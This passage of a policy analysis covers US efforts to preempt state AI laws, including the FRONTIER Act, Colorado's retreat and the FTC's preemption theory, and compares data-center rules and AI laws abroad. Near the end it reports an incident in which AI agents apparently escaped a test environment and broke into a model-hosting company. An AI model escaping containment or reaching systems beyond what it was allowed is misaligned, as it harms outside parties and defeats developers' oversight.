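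In the Netherlands, power over very large data centers moved from municipalities to the national government. Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer had paused new data centers in 2019. The national dispute came later, over a huge data center that Meta planned in Zeewolde with the town council's approval. In February 2022 the national government temporarily stopped municipalities from allowing more data centers of that size, and it later made the restriction permanent outside two northern areas. It was responding mainly to Zeewolde's approval and to national concern about land and renewable electricity, not to a failure of local rules. Meta abandoned the project in July 2022.

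The EU has adopted much lighter rules. Since 2024 it has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report data such as energy and water use. The requirement comes from an energy efficiency directive, which leaves member states free to decide where data centers may go. In April 2025 the Commission announced a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

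The treaties make it hard to adopt a stricter common policy on where data centers are built. Environmental measures that affect town planning or land use generally need the consent of every member government, so Ireland and the Netherlands could not impose their limits on countries that want more data centers.

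## What has happened to AI rules in the United States, with three other countries for comparison

The White House, members of both parties in Congress and many technology companies have asked for national rules that would displace state AI laws. Congress had enacted none by early December 2026. The table scores each attempt by the furthest stage it reached.

| Date | Attempt | Furthest stage | Reason for the score |
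|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Formal proposal | The House passed it, but the Senate removed it |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Demand | An order cannot displace state law |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Demand | It asked Congress for a law but was not a bill |
| June 4, 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Demand | The sponsors released it for comment only |
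| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Demand | It would only give the agency's reading of existing law |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Formal proposal | The sponsors introduced it, and it went to committee |
| September 29, 2026 | White House accord with six companies | None | The companies made voluntary promises |
| November 19, 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Demand | No bill text has appeared |

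### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The moratorium would have been null preemption, because it included no federal rules to replace those laws. Its supporters put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without the sixty votes the 2009 climate bill needed.

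On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. A later bill text from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes a preemption section alongside sections that make AI developers liable for harm, so she did not object to every kind of preemption.

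*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt that November. Republicans hoped to attach the preemption language to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but congressional leaders left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In his executive order of December 11, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from a federal broadband program's money for anything other than building networks.

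The order binds federal agencies but leaves every state law in force. To remove one, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. That is difficult because Congress has passed so little on AI, and the Supreme Court's pork ruling rejected the broadest challenge to state rules that affect other states. Under the funding condition, a state can still keep its law if it is willing to give up the federal money.

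In its March 20 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By then the administration was also pressing state legislatures. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had no opposition in a House committee but died in the state senate. Utah lost no authority, and Fiefia can try again. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

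### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It would have required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems would also have had to assess the systems' effects and tell people when one helped decide their case. These mostly use-level rules covered anyone doing business in the state.

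The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

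No authority moved to the federal government. Congress did not override the act, no judge found it preempted, and Colorado's legislature could restore the old text next year. This is a case of a state keeping its power but using less of it. The lawsuits probably added pressure, but they cannot explain a retreat that began with the governor's doubts in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Opposition from businesses within the state better explains the earlier steps. Companies can threaten to hire or invest elsewhere even when the rule would still apply to their dealings with Coloradans.

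Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill despite similar pressure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him on May 7 to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment".

#### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On July 1, seven weeks after Colorado replaced its act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and Trump's order had asked it to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The reasoning is roughly that a state law against discriminatory results may push a developer to change accurate answers, which would deceive users, so no company could obey both laws. The draft statement applied this reasoning to laws like Colorado's,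 calling them "impliedly preempted" to the extent that they conflict with federal regulation.

EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. That is right about the agency's statement, which would not bind any state. But a judge could still adopt its theory in a lawsuit, which would shift authority away from the states through an old statute written without AI in mind. The theory's weakest step is the claim of deception, because a developer could often avoid discriminatory results without misleading anybody, for instance by leaving out a factor that has little to do with job performance.

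### Building AI and using it

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page text that, for three years, would have preempted state laws on developing AI models. It would also have required the largest developers to plan for risks before releasing a model and to report serious incidents.

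The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the draft would have displaced state and local laws "specifically targeting" the development of models, while sparing general laws, common law claims and laws on how people use AI. For example, a state could not have required a developer to test a hiring model for bias before release, but it could still have fined an employer who used the model to discriminate.

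This division makes some sense because a developer releases one model for the whole country, whereas an employer uses it on applicants in a particular place. But rules on use also change how developers build. If a state fines employers for using biased hiring tools, employers will want tested tools, and developers will test them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both a developer and a deployer, so a state that tells it what the chatbot may say could be regulating either activity.

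The draft made the problem worse by leaving the scope of "development" unclear. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could preempt several state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois on frontier models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

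The federal duties closely resembled California's. Like SB 53, the draft gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury, and counted a developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million. Although the draft would override state laws, much of its content came from them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on July 23.

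The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States could still pass general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The bill drops the June draft's three-year time limit, so the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

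The sponsors evidently meant the clause to cover existing laws, although "new" could be read as sparing them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute it targets. The three subjects cover at least six of the ten kinds of duty in those laws: safety frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, machine-readable summaries, incident reports and audits. They don't cover whistleblower protection, so California and Illinois would presumably keep theirs. Whether they cover the duties on misleading statements, disclosure statements and fees is open to argument.

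The national rules would be stricter than the state rules they replaced. State law lets a developer choose its own precautions and holds it to them. Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

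States would keep some enforcement power. Their attorneys general could ask to receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, although a federal suit over the same violation would take priority. This resembles the Swiss bargains that Mueller and Fenna described, in which the cantons gave up lawmaking power but kept applying the law.

#### Where the ceiling is wider than the rules

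The bill's duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its clause preempting state law covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A state therefore could not require a company with a smaller model to disclose catastrophic risks, even though no federal duty would apply to that company. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. The result would be null preemption (blocking state rules without setting federal ones) for models just behind the frontier, which California's legislature had singled out as a possible future danger.

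A second gap is in timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, points out that the ceiling would apply at once, while the market for licensed verification would take years to develop. Even the simpler duty to publish a safety framework would begin only a year after enactment. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, California might have lost the power to enforce its framework rule that month, with no federal rule in its place until December 2027. Food makers had a longer gap of this kind after 2016.

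The same group, ARI, also worries that courts might apply the clause to harms to patients and consumers. The text gives some basis for this worry, because it limits the subjects of disclosure and audits to catastrophic risk but not the subject of incident reports, which includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation". The clause might therefore stop a state from requiring developers to report dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The exceptions for consumer protection and the use of AI would help the state in court, but it could still lose.

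### After the midterm elections

On September 29, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord imposes no penalties on the companies and does not affect state law. It may still have made a statute seem less necessary to people who thought voluntary commitments would be enough.

The November 3 elections changed the prospects for legislation more. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would also add duties for companies that use AI to build new AI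 models with little human involvement.

The day before, California had published recommendations for further AI safety laws, covering safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The July bill would have blocked many such rules, while a floor would allow most of them.

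How much room states have depends on whether judges compare the laws one duty at a time or as wholes. Suppose the federal act gives developers 48 hours to report an incident and requires no disclosure statement, while New York gives them 72 hours but requires the statement. If judges compare one duty at a time, New York loses its deadline but keeps its disclosure requirement. If they compare the laws as wholes, they have to decide whether a faster report is worth more than a disclosure statement, and New York keeps or loses both rules. Trahan has not yet released text that settles which comparison applies.

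With a floor, the companies also wouldn't get most of what they wanted. A developer that now follows three state laws would have to follow a federal one too, and a fourth state could add another. Some companies may therefore prefer no federal law, as the heater maker would.

Democrats still cannot pass the bill alone. Even if all 56 of their senators support it, they need four Republicans to end debate and the signature of a president who asked for a minimal burden. But more voters now care about the issue. Lau and colleagues report an exit poll in which more than half said AI and data centers strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

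This year's effort to use the annual defense bill concerns chip exports. Lau and colleagues describe several proposed provisions, one of which would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the bill. States have never controlled exports, so these restrictions would not take any power from them.

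### What each side asked for

Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, told a panel on December 1 that preemption for its own sake was "not really an objective" and that the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his main example: online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. These requirements contradict each other, and states copying one another's laws would not fix that. But the FRONTIER Act leaves the protection of minors to the states. The bill would therefore remove rules on which the three state laws mostly agree and keep the ones Schruers finds hardest to reconcile.

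CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The 131 laws are a better measure of what companies have to follow, though many of them would not apply to any given company.

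The companies wanted different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic and OpenAI later supported the Illinois law.

State legislators of both parties mainly asked Congress to leave their powers alone. On June 16, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to attack other state laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, proposed at the December panel that the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he also plans to bring back his Utah bill on catastrophic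 risk, which is compatible with that proposal only if he sees state law as a stopgap until Congress acts.

Safety campaigners want federal rules but object to giving up state laws to get them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". A group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". ARI objects that the July bill would still let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The commerce secretary's emergency power only partly addresses this, because it requires an imminent risk.

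Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology and consumer rights, changed its position and now supports the FRONTIER Act because the July revision left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. EPIC has been harder to satisfy. Its director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflict between state and federal law. This would give companies a common standard if states saw no reason to exceed it, but states could still do so.

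### State laws or security incidents

Companies were asking for federal preemption of state AI rules before the security scares of 2026. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for it in March 2025. They were responding to Colorado's act, passed ten months earlier, to hundreds of pending bills, and to California's SB 1047, a bill on large models and computing clusters that the legislature approved but the governor vetoed. CCIA published its estimate in November 2025, two months after California enacted SB 53.

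By May 2026, policy analysts were describing a growing lobbying effort by major technology firms after a surge of state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). One of the analysts, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, warned that preemption would become harder the longer Congress waited because the states' laws differed, and the history of privacy law supports his warning.

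Two events then alarmed Washington for other reasons. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bullock credits the Mythos announcement with a remarkable shift among Trump's officials. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws.

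The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cited both kinds of reason in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", and the release lists preventing a patchwork as a purpose of the national standard. Representative Erin Houchin pointed to the AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

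State laws explain the bill's ceiling on state rules, since a security incident is no reason to stop California from requiring safety reports. The incidents better explain why the federal duties became stricter between June and July, when the sponsors added the power to suspend a model. Daniel Parshall, who runs an AI policy institute and praised the revision, thought the sponsors had been "watching the same news as the rest of us" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The July incident became public only days before the bill, so Mythos more likely influenced most of the drafting.

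The car laws of the 1960s also had two causes. Smog led to the national standards, and differing state rules led to the ceiling. The evidence that state laws prompted the AI ceiling is nearly as direct, since the sponsors name three of those laws in their own summary. Congress passed the car laws but has so far not passed the AI ceiling.

### South Korea, China and Canada

Three other countries offer a rough check on how much state rules matter. State rules are not necessary for a national AI law if a country adopts one without them, and they are not sufficient if states regulate and no national law follows.

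South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers AI that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, requires labels on some AI-generated content, and adds safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. South Korea is a unitary country where local governments can legislate only within limits set by national law, and it had no patchwork of local AI rules for the act to replace. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, so the act took effect well before much enforcement was possible.

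Some Chinese cities regulated AI early, though at least one national rule came first. A national rule on the algorithms that recommend content took effect in March 2022. Shanghai's regulation on the AI industry took effect that October, and Shenzhen's a month later. National rules on AI-altered images and audio followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI, which produces text or images on request, in August.

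The two cities were mostly trying to attract AI companies. Shenzhen's regulation promised them support and let them try out low-risk products that had no national standard yet. Shanghai's provided for a list of minor violations that officials would not punish. Companies had no reason to seek relief from such rules, and the national rules addressed other matters, above all what AI systems may say or show the public. The national rules on generative AI came nine months after ChatGPT appeared, which explains their timing better than Shenzhen's regulation does. China's central government often tries out policies in cities, but these two were testing ways to promote an industry. The central government has enforced its own rules. In 2025 the national internet regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in one campaign.

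Canada's federal government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. Nine months earlier, Quebec had passed a privacy law that has required organizations since September 2023 to tell people when a computer alone makes a decision about them. The federal bill proposed "common requirements, applicable across Canada". That wording is weak evidence that Quebec's law prompted the bill, because after the securities ruling of 2011, a federal bill on commerce needed to look national in scope. An EU law under Article 114 similarly needs to mention diverging rules.

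The Canadian bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. It had already been strongly criticized for leaving its most important definitions to later regulations. Meanwhile, Ontario kept legislating. Since January 2026, many employers there have had to disclose in job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants.

| Country | Rules below the national level | National rules | Furthest stage of the national rules |
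|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rules on models and uses in several states | Bills, but no general AI law | Formal proposal |
| Canada | Rules on some uses in Quebec and Ontario | A bill that died in 2025 | Formal proposal |
| South Korea | No patchwork of AI rules | AI Basic Act | Enactment |
| China | City regulations that mostly promote AI | Several binding measures | Enforcement |

South Korea's AI law shows that a country can pass a national law without state rules prompting it. The EU's AI Act is weaker evidence for this, because EU lawmakers expected national rules to diverge, which gave them a reason to act that South Korea's legislators did not have.

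The evidence that state rules are not sufficient is weaker. Congress took six years to follow California on car emissions and thirteen on toxic chemicals. Colorado passed its AI Act only in 2024 and California enacted SB 53 only in 2025, so the lack of a federal law in December 2026 could mean either failure or ordinary delay. Canada's provinces have put less pressure on companies than American states have, because the provincial rules concern particular uses and require little more than a notice.

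The form of government is a likelier explanation than state rules for the table's apparent evidence against the claim. The two countries with binding state or provincial rules are the two without a national law, but they are also federations. South Korea and China are unitary, so their national governments did not have to take lawmaking power from states that could defend it. In the United States and Canada, states and provinces could regulate before the national government did, and more people could block a federal bill. A federation whose states had not regulated AI would be a fairer comparison, because its national legislature would face similar obstacles but have no state AI laws to respond to.
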